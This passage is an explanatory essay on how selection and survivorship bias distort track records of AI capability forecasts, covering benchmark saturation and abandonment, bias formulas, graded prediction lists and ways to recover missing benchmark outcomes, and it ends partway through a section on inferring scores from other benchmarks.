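# Survivorship and selection bias in track records of AI capability forecasts

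## Forecast records and how selection distorts them

An AI capability forecast is a claim about what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do by a given date. Companies, governments and researchers plan around such forecasts. Nobody can check a forecast about 2035 yet, so people usually judge forecasters by older forecasts whose dates have passed. A track record is a set of past forecasts compared with what happened.

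A track record contains only checkable forecasts. Whether a forecast is checkable often depends on how AI progress went, so a conclusion drawn from the record can be wrong even if every number in it is right.

### What a forecast looks like

Most checkable AI forecasts concern benchmarks, which are fixed tests with scoring rules that researchers use to compare AI systems. A typical forecasting question, Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026), concerns Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects. It specifies that the top score will be taken from a dashboard kept by the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and gives the day and approximate hour of the reading. In early February 2026 the top score was 38.3%. The first forecasters on the question put a 34% chance on a final score from 50 up to 55, a 45% chance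 on 55 up to 65, and a 21% chance on 65 up to 75.

This is a fixed-date question, meaning one about the state of the world on a stated day. It resolves whether progress is fast or slow, provided the dashboard still exists. A date question, such as "when will a model first score 90%?", resolves only once the event has happened. There are also yes/no questions with a deadline, such as Metaculus' *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026*, which concerned a test of very hard mathematics problems and resolved No.

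Resolving a forecasting question means deciding what its outcome was. On Metaculus, a large forecasting platform, only administrators can do this. They may resolve a question as "Ambiguous" if the facts are too unclear, for instance because the expected data source has disappeared, or as "Annulled" if the facts are clear but an assumption behind the question failed. In both cases, nobody receives a score.

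Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs FrontierMath, released a new version of the benchmark in June 2026 to deal with errors in 42% of the problems. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12, as its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records. Under the rules of Manifold's prediction market question *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, an updated test of comparable difficulty counts. Metaculus annulled the Tier 4 part of its question *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks*, which asked about scores before September 2026. Whatever prompted the annulment, forecasts on FrontierMath's hardest tier in the same year will enter Manifold's record but not Metaculus's.

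### Scoring

The simplest score is the signed error, the outcome minus the forecast. A positive value means progress was faster than forecast. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a survey in which the median respondent expected a top score of 62% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, by the end of 2025. The top score was 82%, an error of +20 points. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, the forecast was 88% and the outcome was 80.9%, an error of −7.1 points. The mean of the two errors is +6.45 points.

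Reported outcomes can also change later. Epoch AI first gave 66.3% as the result for OSWorld, a test of computer use, and later changed it to 72.6%. The forecast was 60%, so the revision doubled the error from +6.3 to +12.6 percentage points.

Forecasts stated as probabilities need a different measure, usually the Brier score. This is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Someone who gives an event 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it does not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed the score for weather forecasts, in a version that counts the yes side and the no side separately, so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives twice the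 modern figure for yes/no questions.

Respondents to the same survey estimated the chance that OpenAI's ratings of its own models' risk would rise during 2025 in each of four areas. The median estimates were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, 65% for model autonomy, and 40% for persuasion. The first three ratings rose, but OpenAI dropped the persuasion category, so that question was never resolved. The squared errors for the other three are 0.16, 0.49 and 0.12, and their mean is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. An outcome for persuasion would have lowered the mean to 0.23 if the rating had not risen, or raised it to 0.28 if it had. Four questions are far too few to judge anyone by, but losing one was enough to affect whether these forecasts scored better or worse than constant answers of 50%.

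Coverage, the score for forecasts stated as ranges, is the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals. If a forecaster gives twenty intervals and claims 80% confidence in each, about sixteen should contain the outcome. If only eleven do, coverage is 55% and the intervals were too narrow. On Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025* (2024), an early group of 15 forecasters had a median of 65.7% and a central 50% interval of 52% to 78.5%. The survey's version of the same question resolved at 40.7%, below that interval. One miss doesn't show poor calibration, since half of all well-calibrated 50% intervals should miss. Measuring coverage takes many outcomes, which makes it sensitive to missing ones.

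### Benchmarks that stop moving

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and score close to the benchmark's ceiling. If the top models are indistinguishable but not close to the ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated. For example, five top models scoring around 97% on a clean test suggest saturation, while five scoring around 40% suggest stagnation. A better model may still score well above a stagnant group.

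Akhtar and colleagues found high or very high saturation in 29 of the 60 benchmarks they studied. That count probably includes some benchmarks where scores have only stagnated. Their index measures how tightly the top five scores cluster relative to noise and treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so it can be high for a test that every model does badly on.

A benchmark is abandoned when new results stop appearing, whether or not it is saturated. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) use "disbanded" in much the same sense in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*. They also point out that top scores can flatten because the technology stalled, researchers lost interest, or the scores hit the ceiling. Someone who forecast a low score will look right in the first two cases but deserves credit only in the first. Only 51% of the 3,765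 benchmarks in their data, which ran to mid-2022, had results from three or more points in time.

### Selection bias and its size

Selection bias is error that arises when a case's outcome, or something related to it, affects whether the case is counted. Survivorship bias is selection bias caused by including only the cases that survived until the count. For example, an average over the benchmarks that developers still report today leaves out the ones they stopped reporting.

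Cases missing at random make an average noisier but do not bias it. The gaps in public data on AI do not look random. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) assembled records on a selected sample of 62 systems. Estimates of training compute (the amount of calculation used to build a model) existed for all 35 systems whose weights anyone can download, but for only 8 of the 27 closed ones. The evaluation organisation METR had published another common measure, the length of task that a model completes half the time, for 26 systems, all of them closed. Only seven systems had both figures. The gaps follow developers' disclosure habits, and Costa concludes that analysts cannot safely treat them as random.

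Survey statisticians worked out long ago how much damage this does to an average, because some people never answer surveys. Let *w* be the share of cases that are missing, *O* the mean among the observed cases and *M* the mean among the missing ones. The true mean is a weighted average of the two groups:

true mean = (1 − *w*) × *O* + *w* × *M*

Subtracting this from the observed mean leaves

bias = *O* − true mean = *w* × (*O* − *M*)

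The bias is the share of forecasts with missing outcomes times the difference between the observed and missing mean errors. In a hypothetical record of 100 forecasts, sixty have outcomes, with a mean signed error of +10 points. The other forty have no measured outcomes, but their mean error would have been −5. The true mean is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−5) = +4, so the bias is 0.4 × 15 = +6. Forecasters underestimated progress by 4 points on average, but the recorded average is 10.

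Nonresponse bias depends on both how many people do not respond and how much they differ from those who do, so a high response rate does not guarantee that the bias is small. Groves and Couper, in *Designing Surveys Acknowledging Nonresponse*, illustrate this with quarterly spending on clothes. Respondents spend $201 on average. If 40% of the sample does not respond and those people average $228, the survey's estimate is $10.80 too low. If only 5% do not respond but they average $501, it is $15 too low. If 40% do not respond and they average $501, it is $120 too low.

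The direction of the bias matters as much as its size, and for forecasts it is usually what is in dispute. *Role of survey response rates on valid inference*, on surveys of HIV prevalence, derives the same formula from the same weighted average but takes the absolute value of the difference, which gives only the size. If the forty missing forecasts in the invented record had a mean error of +25 instead of −5, the true mean error would be +16 and the record would understate how slow the forecasters were. In practice nobody knows *M*, so corrections have to rely on weighting the observed cases or on bounds for the missing ones.

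### Three distortions

Selection can distort a track record in three ways, and correcting one may not help with the others. The verification guide of the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a body of weather scientists, similarly defines bias, skill and reliability as separate qualities of a forecast.

Selection can make forecasters look too slow when they were too fast, or the reverse. This nearly happened with the Cybench forecast. Many respondents expected developers not to publicize good results on Cybench, because a high score on a hacking test invites scrutiny. If developers had withheld those results, the record would have lost the +20 error, and the mean of the two errors worked out above would have changed from +6.45 to −7.1, the error on SWE-bench Verified alone.

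Selection can also inflate skill, which is accuracy relative to a simple reference forecast. Brier's ten example forecasts of rain scored 0.19 on the original scale, against 0.42 for giving rain a 30% chance every time, so they removed a little over half of the reference's error. Selection inflates skill if hard questions drop out, and it can do so unevenly. Suppose two groups are equally good, and both would have scored 0.10 worse on the lost questions than on the ones that resolved. If one group lost 10% of its questions and the other lost 40%, their scores would look better by 0.01 and 0.04, giving the second group a false advantage of 0.03. Selecting the forecasters distorts the record even more. If 1,024 people answer ten yes/no questions by tossing a coin, on average one will get all ten right, and others will quote that person.

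A record can overstate certainty even when its mean error is correct. In the earlier example, the sixty observed forecasts had a mean error of +10. If half of the missing forty had errors of +40 and half had errors of −20, their mean would also be +10. The formula would then give a bias of zero, even though the record omits many large misses. If 48 of the sixty observed 80% intervals contained the outcome, coverage would look perfect, but if only 20 of the missing forty did, true coverage would be 68%. A record can also overstate how much evidence supports it. In Costa's audit, 52 of the 71 substantive measurements came from a single METR programme, and by a standard measure of concentration the 71 were equivalent to fewer than two equally represented sources. An error in that programme's method would affect most of the data.

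### Where cases go missing

Cases drop out, or enter with the wrong value, at six points between the writing of a forecast and the publication of a track record:

- People choose which benchmarks to ask about and later which to study, and they favour prominent ones; Akhtar and colleagues, for example, took benchmarks from developers' reports only if at least five reports had used them.
- Developers and leaderboard keepers stop reporting results, so that an old top score stands in for a newer one that nobody measured or published.
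- Date questions stay open until the event happens, so a record compiled early holds the events that came soon and none of those still to come, which tends to make forecasters look too slow.
- Platforms cancel questions when a test changes, a source closes or the wording fails.
- Some scores are flawed, because the test contains errors or because its questions were in the model's training data, and the forecast then stays in the record beside a false outcome.
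- Analysts try several forecasting methods on past data and publish the one that fitted best, while the methods that failed leave no trace.

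## Deciding which forecasts and benchmarks belong in the record

Before looking at any outcomes, the auditor of a track record should list what belongs in it. Statisticians use the term "target population" for the full set of cases a study aims to describe. For AI forecasts, it might be every question about a benchmark's top score that opened on Metaculus in 2025, or every prediction that one publisher printed from 2018 to 2025. Both definitions cover the same forecasts regardless of what happened later, whereas "all resolved questions about AI" covers only the questions that went on to resolve.

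A useful check on any inclusion rule is whether someone could have applied it on the day the forecast came out. Rules based on a question's wording or opening date pass this check, but rules based on how many results a benchmark later collected or whether people still discuss the forecast do not. After using the rule to list the cases, the auditor follows every one and reports how many drop out at each step. Few studies of benchmarks work this way, but those that do show how much a later filter can remove.

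### How a catalogue shrinks

Ott and colleagues took their 3,765 vision and language benchmarks from Papers With Code, then the largest public collection of AI results. A benchmark needed just one reported result to enter the catalogue, and only about half had results from three or more dates. The researchers needed longer histories to study the shape of progress, so they kept only benchmarks with at least five record scores over at least a year. This left 654 benchmarks, or 17%.

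An algorithm then grouped 1,079 curves by shape. It put 460 in a group that resembles continuous growth, 378 in one that rises early and then flattens, and 241 in one that stays flat for a long time and then jumps. A benchmark with several metrics has several curves, so it can be counted more than once.

A benchmark needs five entries in its series of records to qualify, so somebody must have beaten the old record at least four times. The first figure therefore can't be read as a 43% chance that a new benchmark will show steady progress. If the first model scored 30% on a test and nobody ever did better, that test could not qualify, and forecasts of rapid improvement on it would have been too high. Leaving such tests out makes forecasters look more prone to underestimate progress than they were. The rule also excludes tests that the first model solved outright, which has the opposite effect.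 Most of the excluded benchmarks probably never attracted many users, and nobody knows how fast models would have improved on them.

Ott and colleagues also mapped when language benchmarks fell out of use. For each year, they classed a benchmark as new, setting a record, setting no record, or "disbanded", meaning abandoned. They classed few benchmarks as disbanded before 2020 and many more afterwards. The peak in 2021 is partly an effect of the data ending in mid-2022, since a benchmark between two results looks the same as an abandoned one. The map also omits benchmarks with fewer than three results, including any abandoned after one or two, so the low early numbers hold only for benchmarks that had already gained some use.

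Ott and colleagues estimated that the Papers With Code catalogue held about a third of the papers with record results, based on a random sample of 365 papers that cited one or more of twenty datasets. So some benchmarks that look abandoned may have had later results that nobody entered.

Evaluations in specialised fields are still scattered across many benchmarks. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026), on models for satellite and aerial images, counts 401 benchmarks. The three most popular account for 10.6% of all evaluations, and most of the others appear in only one or two papers.

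### A saturation rate for benchmarks that lasted

Akhtar and colleagues found 190 benchmarks in 61 documents published between January 2022 and November 2025 by major developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. They kept only those that appeared in at least five reports, tested only text, and had a reasonably current leaderboard with several models. BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 crowdsourced tasks, failed the leaderboard condition, although a selection of its harder tasks, BIG-Bench Hard, is in the final sample. The researchers then added benchmarks of underrepresented kinds, such as multilingual ones, which brought the sample to 60. Because of these additions, 60 out of 190 is not the share of benchmarks that survived the screening.

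Their saturation index compares the gap between the best and the fifth-best model with the noise in the two scores. Let *s* be a model's score as a fraction and *n* the number of questions in the test. The noise in one score is

SE(*s*) = √( *s*(1 − *s*) / √*n* )

The textbook formula divides by *n*. Akhtar and colleagues divide by √*n*, because with the full *n* the largest tests would have almost no noise and would hardly ever count as saturated. The noise in the gap combines the two errors:

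SE(gap) = √( SE(*s*₁)² + SE(*s*₅)² )

The index is then

*S* = exp(−*R*²), where *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE(gap)

The saturation measure equals 1 when the first- and fifth-ranked models tie, and falls towards 0 as the gap between them grows relative to the noise. A value of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation, and 0.9 or more as very high.

Math-500, for example, is a set of 500 mathematics problems. The best model scored 99.2% and the fifth-best 98.2%. The square root of 500 is 22.4, so the squared errors are 0.992 × 0.008 / 22.4 = 0.00035 and 0.982 × 0.018 / 22.4 = 0.00079. They add up to 0.00114, and the noise is the square root of that sum, 0.034. The gap of 0.010 between the scores is about 0.30 times the noise, which gives an index of exp(−0.087) = 0.92.

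With the textbook formula, the noise would be only 0.007, *R* would be 1.4, and the index would drop to 0.14. That counts as low saturation, even though the best model misses only four questions on the test. When Akhtar and colleagues applied this formula to all 60 benchmarks, only 18.3% stayed in the same one of five saturation categories, though the ranking changed little. The index is therefore useful for ranking benchmarks, but the count of 29 saturated benchmarks out of 60 is uncertain because it depends on the noise formula.

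LiveBench, whose questions change regularly, gets 0.99, higher than Math-500, although its top scores are only around 79%. Both tests are in the "very high" category, but a forecast of 95% on each would have been roughly right for Math-500 and badly wrong for LiveBench.

Even a perfect index would give only the saturation rate among benchmarks that stayed in use. It is hard to say whether the rate for all benchmarks is higher or lower:

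- Collecting five reports takes time, so the rule favours older tests. In the sample, 55% of benchmarks more than five years old were saturated, against 43% of those under two years old, a difference that could be chance.
- Developers stop reporting tests that their models have solved, and once the leaderboard goes stale the test is no longer eligible. That removes saturated benchmarks.
- Tests that models did badly on may never have caught on, which removes unsaturated ones.

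Within the sample, Akhtar and colleagues found almost no correlation between how many reports used a benchmark and how saturated it was. This is mildly reassuring, but it is weak evidence about benchmarks with one to four reports, which the rule mostly excluded. If all sixty benchmarks in the sample had come from the original 190, the saturation rate for the whole list could have been anywhere from 15%, if none of the other 130 were saturated, to 84%, if all of them were.

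### What developers choose to show

A rule based on developers' reports depends on choices that vary greatly between companies. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) collected all 231 benchmarks that eleven developers mentioned when announcing 139 model releases in 2025. Of these, 146 (63%) were each mentioned by only one developer, and 89 appeared in only one release. Only 65 appeared in five or more. Requiring a benchmark to appear in at least five releases that year would thus have excluded 72% of them, and requiring two would have excluded 39%. Even the most popular benchmark, the mathematics test AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements. Developers may have published other scores in their longer technical documents, which Baack and colleagues did not cover.

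Developers' labels are also a poor basis for choosing benchmarks. LiveCodeBench is a programming test, but Baack and colleagues found that only 53.7% of announcements presented it as one. Others listed it under reasoning or agents, and one developer moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". An audit of coding forecasts should use the category given by the benchmark's creators.

Missing scores are normal. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) assembles public results for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and finds only 23.3% of the 11,172 possible scores. The reasons for a gap are usually unclear. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that developers may omit a test because it is saturated or for reasons of strategy, cost or positioning.

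These reasons for not reporting a score call for opposite corrections. The record has probably lost a positive error if the developer of the best model skipped a test that the model would have solved, and a negative error if every new model did badly and their developers kept quiet. An auditor who assumes that every unreported benchmark was saturated will make forecasters seem to have underestimated progress.

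A routinely reported benchmark can disappear from new models' results within months. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) lists MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam from 2020, among the tests reported for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. By August, according to the comparison of Indian models, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 had no MMLU score. A 2025 forecast of the top MMLU score at the end of 2026 might therefore resolve on an older model's result, unless somebody tests the new models.

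Some abilities have never had a benchmark. *SLR-Eval* (2026) surveys 39 releases from October 2025 to October 2026 that reported results on public coding benchmarks, 26 benchmarks in total. According to their public documentation, none includes tasks in which a model must judge whether the behaviour required of a program is itself sound. Even a complete record based on these benchmarks would omit that part of a programmer's job.

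Some researchers filter in the other direction and deliberately exclude results from saturated benchmarks. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) uses developers' results on 24 benchmarks to estimate how often new releases bring an advance. It cuts off the data for MMLU and two other saturated tests at the date of each test's last record score, because later scores are stuck at the ceiling and would distort the estimate. This is sensible in a study of release schedules, but in a forecast record it would delete the years when scores stayed flat. If a test had top scores of 60, 75, 88 and 95 in successive years, followed by two more years at 95, the average gain would be 7 points a year over the whole period but 11.7 up to the last record score. With the cutoff, anyone who correctly forecast no change in the last two years would also get no credit.

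### Choosing forecasts

The people who compile forecast records also decide which forecasts to include, and two public records show how much depends on this.

Each edition of the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with roughly ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the following edition grades all of them. Of the 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, the publisher counts 33 as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses, a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. These predictions form a cohort, meaning a set of forecasts that met a stated rule at a stated date and that someone then followed regardless of outcome. The publisher cannot quietly leave out a failure, because the list was public a year earlier. It also keeps a page of calls that it thinks mattered, which includes the full totals.

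Complete inclusion doesn't protect against generous grading, and the publisher, which grades its own predictions, tells readers to be suspicious of the partial hits. Some full hits deserve suspicion as well. The index of verdicts, State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), gives a reason for each grade:

- One prediction was that small models would match the record on ImageNet, an image-recognition test. It counts as a hit although the model in question "almost matched" the record, with 89.53% against 90.88%.
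- Another was that an AI-generated song would reach the top ten of the US Billboard chart or Spotify's top hits of 2024. The reason for the hit cites an earlier song and one that reached number 27 in Germany.
- A third was that a large AI company would acquire a maker of chips for running models. A note says that the 2024 edition broadened this to "acquires or builds", although the publisher's stated policy is never to edit the wording.

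Counting these three as misses lowers the hit rate from 48% to 43%. The latest batch's score depends even more on the grader, since five of its ten predictions are partial hits. The score is 45% if partial hits get half credit and 20% if they get none. One of the five was that opposition to data centres would sway elections in 2026, and the publisher graded it before the November vote.

The predictions are also poorly suited to a study of AI capabilities. Only 16 of the 59 that the publisher had graded by July 2026 were about research, and many of the rest were about acquisitions, investment or regulation. With half credit, the research predictions scored 63% and the investment predictions, of which there were only four, scored 38%. An auditor interested in capabilities should select the relevant predictions by their wording, with the grades hidden. The predictions don't include probabilities,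 so nobody can compute a Brier score for them.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) instead logs what it calls the "loudest public predictions" about AI. Of the eleven forecasts in its 4 September 2026 issue, five are settled, one as a hit and four as misses. This 20% hit rate is less than half the State of AI Report's, but the difference is almost no evidence of who forecasts better.

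It is hard to judge how prominent a forecast was without knowing its outcome. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would do better than them within five years. The claim entered the ledger in June 2026, five years after its deadline, when it was already clear that the number of radiologists had grown. People repeat the remark largely because it failed, and it might well be less famous if it had come true.

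This kind of selection favors failed predictions of fast progress. All four misses are claims that AI would do something sooner than it did: replace radiologists, write 90% of code, become smarter than any human, and join the workforce as agents. The one hit is a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which the ledger credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who had bet on it against the researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano, who thought the medal less likely, has no entry. Predictions that AI will not do something soon tend to get less attention, and when they fail they are rarely listed. A reader of the ledger would conclude that forecasters expect too much of AI, which may be true, but the choice of entries would give that impression even if it weren't.

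Entries can also disappear. The AI Forecast Ledger issue of 15 August listed twelve forecasts, seven of them open. Three weeks later it listed eleven, with six open and the same five settled. Losing one forecast out of twelve matters little if the ledger's editors had a good reason. But a record should keep removed entries visible and give the reason for each removal, so that readers can judge whether the removals favour one side.

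### Whether the surviving benchmarks are the ones that matter

One could object that most forgotten benchmarks deserved to be forgotten. If a test was trivial or badly made, a missing forecast about it matters little, and the tests still in use are the ones worth forecasting. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) relies on a similar assumption. For one part of its sample, it keeps only benchmarks that at least two of five recent release reports cite, on the grounds that a test several developers chose independently is important evidence of capability. The rule suits that study because its purpose is to find faults in tests that people rely on now.

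A forecast record is different because the forecasts came first. The objection holds if someone decided which benchmarks were important before the outcomes were known. Baack and colleagues offer a measure that would work: multiply the number of developers that mention a benchmark by the number of releases that mention it, then take the square root of the product. A benchmark that four developers mention in nine releases scores 6. An auditor could compute this score from the 2025 announcements, choose the fifteen highest-scoring benchmarks, and follow forecasts about all of them through 2026, whatever happens to the benchmarks.

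The objection fails if the auditor infers importance from later use, because later use depends partly on how models scored and partly on publicity. Ott and colleagues compared twenty heavily used datasets from 2018 with twenty that hardly anyone used. They found that 35% of the popular datasets had their own leaderboard, compared with none of the others. Half of the popular datasets had a first or last author from a leading company or university, compared with a fifth of the others. Continued use also doesn't show that a test is sound. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Baack and colleagues found that more than 60% of that year's mentions of the test came after the report.

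MMLU, for example, ranks tenth on the 2025 popularity measure, so it would be on a list drawn up at the end of that year, but probably not on one drawn up in August 2026 from the reports of the newest models. An auditor with the earlier list can see that an outcome is missing and look for it.

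## Finding outcomes for benchmarks that were dropped

A forecast that belongs in the record can lack an outcome because people stopped following the benchmark before the forecast's target date. A contest that began in 2021 shows how much these missing outcomes can matter and how hard some are to recover.

### Four benchmarks, then two

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley commissioned forecasts of the top score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June in each year from 2022 to 2025. Some 60 to 70 people made forecasts on the platform Hypermind, with a $5,000 prize pool for each benchmark. MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU test language models. Something Something v2 tests whether a model can recognise what happens in a video. The fourth benchmark measures robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is the share of small photographs that a model still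 sorts correctly into ten categories after an attacker has altered the pixels by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255 to fool it.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 (%) | Result (%) | Signed error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7 | 50.3 | +37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1 | 67.5 | +10.4 |
| CIFAR-10, robust accuracy | 70.4 | 66.6 | −3.8 |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0 | 75.3 | +2.3 |

The mean signed error is +11.6 points, and most of it comes from MATH. Steinhardt published all four results in July 2022 and noted that only the robustness benchmark fell short of its forecast. He found this somewhat worrying because robustness is a safety property, while the other three benchmarks measure capabilities.

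Steinhardt's next review, in 2023, covered only MATH and MMLU, which he called the most notable of the four. Restricting the 2022 results to those two benchmarks would give a mean error of +24.0 points, about twice the mean for all four. Half the cases would be missing, with a mean error of −0.75, so the bias formula gives 0.5 × (24.0 + 0.75), or about +12.4 points. Steinhardt's talk *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (2022), at a workshop on mathematical reasoning, covered only the MATH part of the contest, where the error was +37.6.

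The shorter list also lowers coverage. Two of the four results fell inside the forecasters' 90% intervals, which is poor, but the two on the shorter list, MATH and MMLU, both fell outside, so its coverage is zero. Hypermind's software limited how wide a forecast could be, which may explain some of the misses.

None of this implies an intent to mislead. The full 2022 results were public, and by 2023 other platforms had forecasts on MATH and MMLU for comparison. People tend to follow benchmarks that move fast, and forecasts for those are often too low, so a record can drift towards large positive errors.

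The contest also shows that four outcomes are too few to settle much. The 50.3% on MATH came out on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts resolved, and the previous record was about 7%. If the result had come out a day later, the MATH error would have been −5.7 and the mean error over all four benchmarks +0.8. Even so, the forecasts did underestimate progress on MATH, since the top score a year later was 69.6% and the 2021 forecast for that date was 21%.

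### Recovering the later results

An auditor would have to fill in three later dates for each of the two dropped benchmarks. Steinhardt's 2022 review charts the forecasts but gives numbers for these benchmarks only for June 2022, so the auditor would have to read the later forecasts off the chart or ask Hypermind for them. The benchmark results are scattered across research papers.

| 30 June | Robust CIFAR-10: forecast (%) | Robust CIFAR-10: result (%) | Something Something v2: forecast (%) | Something Something v2: result (%) |
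|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 70.4 | 66.6 | 73.0 | 75.3 |
| 2023 | to be recovered | 66.6 to 71 | to be recovered | 75.3 or more |
| 2024 | to be recovered | 73.7 | to be recovered | 75.3 or more |
| 2025 | to be recovered | probably 73.7 | to be recovered | 75.3 or more |

For robust CIFAR-10, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, put the best accuracy at 71% in December 2023. The record in June 2023 must lie between 66.6%, the record a year earlier, and 71%. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), which first appeared in April 2024, reports 73.71%, an improvement of 3 points on the previous record. That implies a previous record of about 71%, which matches the December figure.

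The 2025 entry is less certain. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists the 73.71% model first on RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for this kind of test, but gives no date for the ranking. A leaderboard can also stay the same because its maintainers have stopped adding results.

The video results are only lower limits, because a top score cannot fall unless somebody finds a fault in it. A lower limit can still show that a forecast was too low. The 2021 forecasts for MATH were 31% for June 2024 and 52% for June 2025, but the record had already reached 69.6% in 2023, so those forecasts were too low by at least 38.6 and 17.6 points. For the video test, the limit of 75.3% shows the direction of the error only if the forecast was below that.

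Even without the missing forecasts, we know that robust accuracy reached the level expected for June 2022 by December 2023, at most eighteen months late. If the forecasters expected it to rise by more than 3.3 points between June 2022 and June 2024, their 2024 forecast was also too high. On MATH, by contrast, models came within two points of the June 2025 forecast three years early. One forecaster outside the contest, in an informal list of predictions for 2022 to 2026, expected over 85% robust accuracy in 2024 but only about 40% on MATH. The robustness prediction was at least 11 points too high, and the MATH prediction was at least 29 points too low.

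Later results count only if they follow the forecast's rules. In August 2023, a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code scored 84.3% on MATH, above the 69.6% record. Critics pointed out that the math contests that the problems come from forbid calculators, and that the forecasting questions assumed the same. An auditor completing the 2024 row for MATH would have to apply the forecasting contest's own wording. Smaller differences in method matter as well. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* reports robustness figures about half a point above the leaderboard's, based on a quarter of the test photographs and without one of the standard attacks.

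Somebody has to find the outcomes for famous benchmarks too. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) closed to new forecasts in June 2025, but an administrator still had to resolve it.

### Why the results stopped

If no later result turns up, the best guess at the missing outcome depends on why people stopped reporting.

Missing outcomes are easiest to estimate when a benchmark was dropped because of **saturation**. If the last top score was 96%, the missing one lies between 96% and 100%. Such cases are now common. *Technical Performance*, a chapter of Stanford HAI's annual review of AI, reports that tests meant to stay hard for years saturate within months.

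**Stagnation** makes the last score a fair estimate, provided that people kept trying to beat it. This seems to be true of robust CIFAR-10, where researchers were still testing new methods in 2026 but the top model dated from 2024. The test itself may be part of the reason. *Adversarial Robustness Limits* finds that accuracy would level off below 100% however large the models became. People also misclassified many of the altered photographs that the best model got wrong, because the attack had changed those pictures so much that the original label no longer fitted. The benchmark is therefore closer to saturation than a score of 73.7% suggests.

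A benchmark is **superseded** when researchers prefer a different test, often because they have lost faith in the old one. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues, 2021) argued that the standard attack on CIFAR-10 is unrealistically strong. Even simple detectors could spot nearly all the altered pictures, and results on such small images did not carry over to larger ones. If researchers drop the benchmark for these reasons, the absence of later outcomes is weak evidence about how the technology developed. Scores on the new benchmark cannot directly replace the missing ones, but results from models tested on both can link the two.

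**Cost** can also end a series of benchmark results. Debenedetti and colleagues found that extra computing power improves robustness less than it improves ordinary training, and that some of the best methods were difficult to reproduce exactly. Someone willing to spend more might have achieved a higher score. The contest asked for the best score anyone had credibly claimed, so forecasters also had to predict whether anyone would spend the money. If the record didn't improve because nobody did, that still counts against a forecast of fast progress.

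If a benchmark was ignored, its last score is only a lower bound, and newer models might do far better. Counting attempts helps distinguish this from stagnation. An unbroken record is evidence of slow progress if ten later papers tried the benchmark and failed to beat it, but not if nobody tested the newer models.

### Running the test again

The most direct remedy is to run the old test on newer models. This is easiest when the benchmark's creators have kept the questions, the scoring code and the earlier models. RobustBench comes close to this ideal because its public software loads the photographs and many of the ranked models, including one from 2019 with a robust accuracy of 59.53%. An auditor can try to reproduce that score before testing newer models the same way.

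However, outsiders cannot run the robustness test's strongest attacks on a model whose weights are secret, because those attacks use the model's internal calculations to find the pixels worth changing. Weaker attacks would give a higher accuracy and a false impression of progress.

To recover the top score for June 2024 with a new run, the auditor should test only models and methods that existed by then, but the result may still exceed any score published at the time. In 2023, for example, Steinhardt noted several improvements that would probably have raised the top MMLU score, but nobody had formally documented them, so the outcome stayed at 86.4%. A new run that included them would give a better estimate of what models could do, but not the outcome that forecasters were asked to predict. The record should list the two numbers separately. Otherwise, rerun benchmarks will seem to have progressed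 faster than those with ordinary published outcomes.

### Inferring a score from other benchmarks

Where nobody can rerun the test, an auditor can estimate the missing score from the models' results elsewhere. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed a method that places models and benchmarks on one scale. It gives each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*. The predicted score is

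score = σ( *a* × (*C* − *D*) ), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

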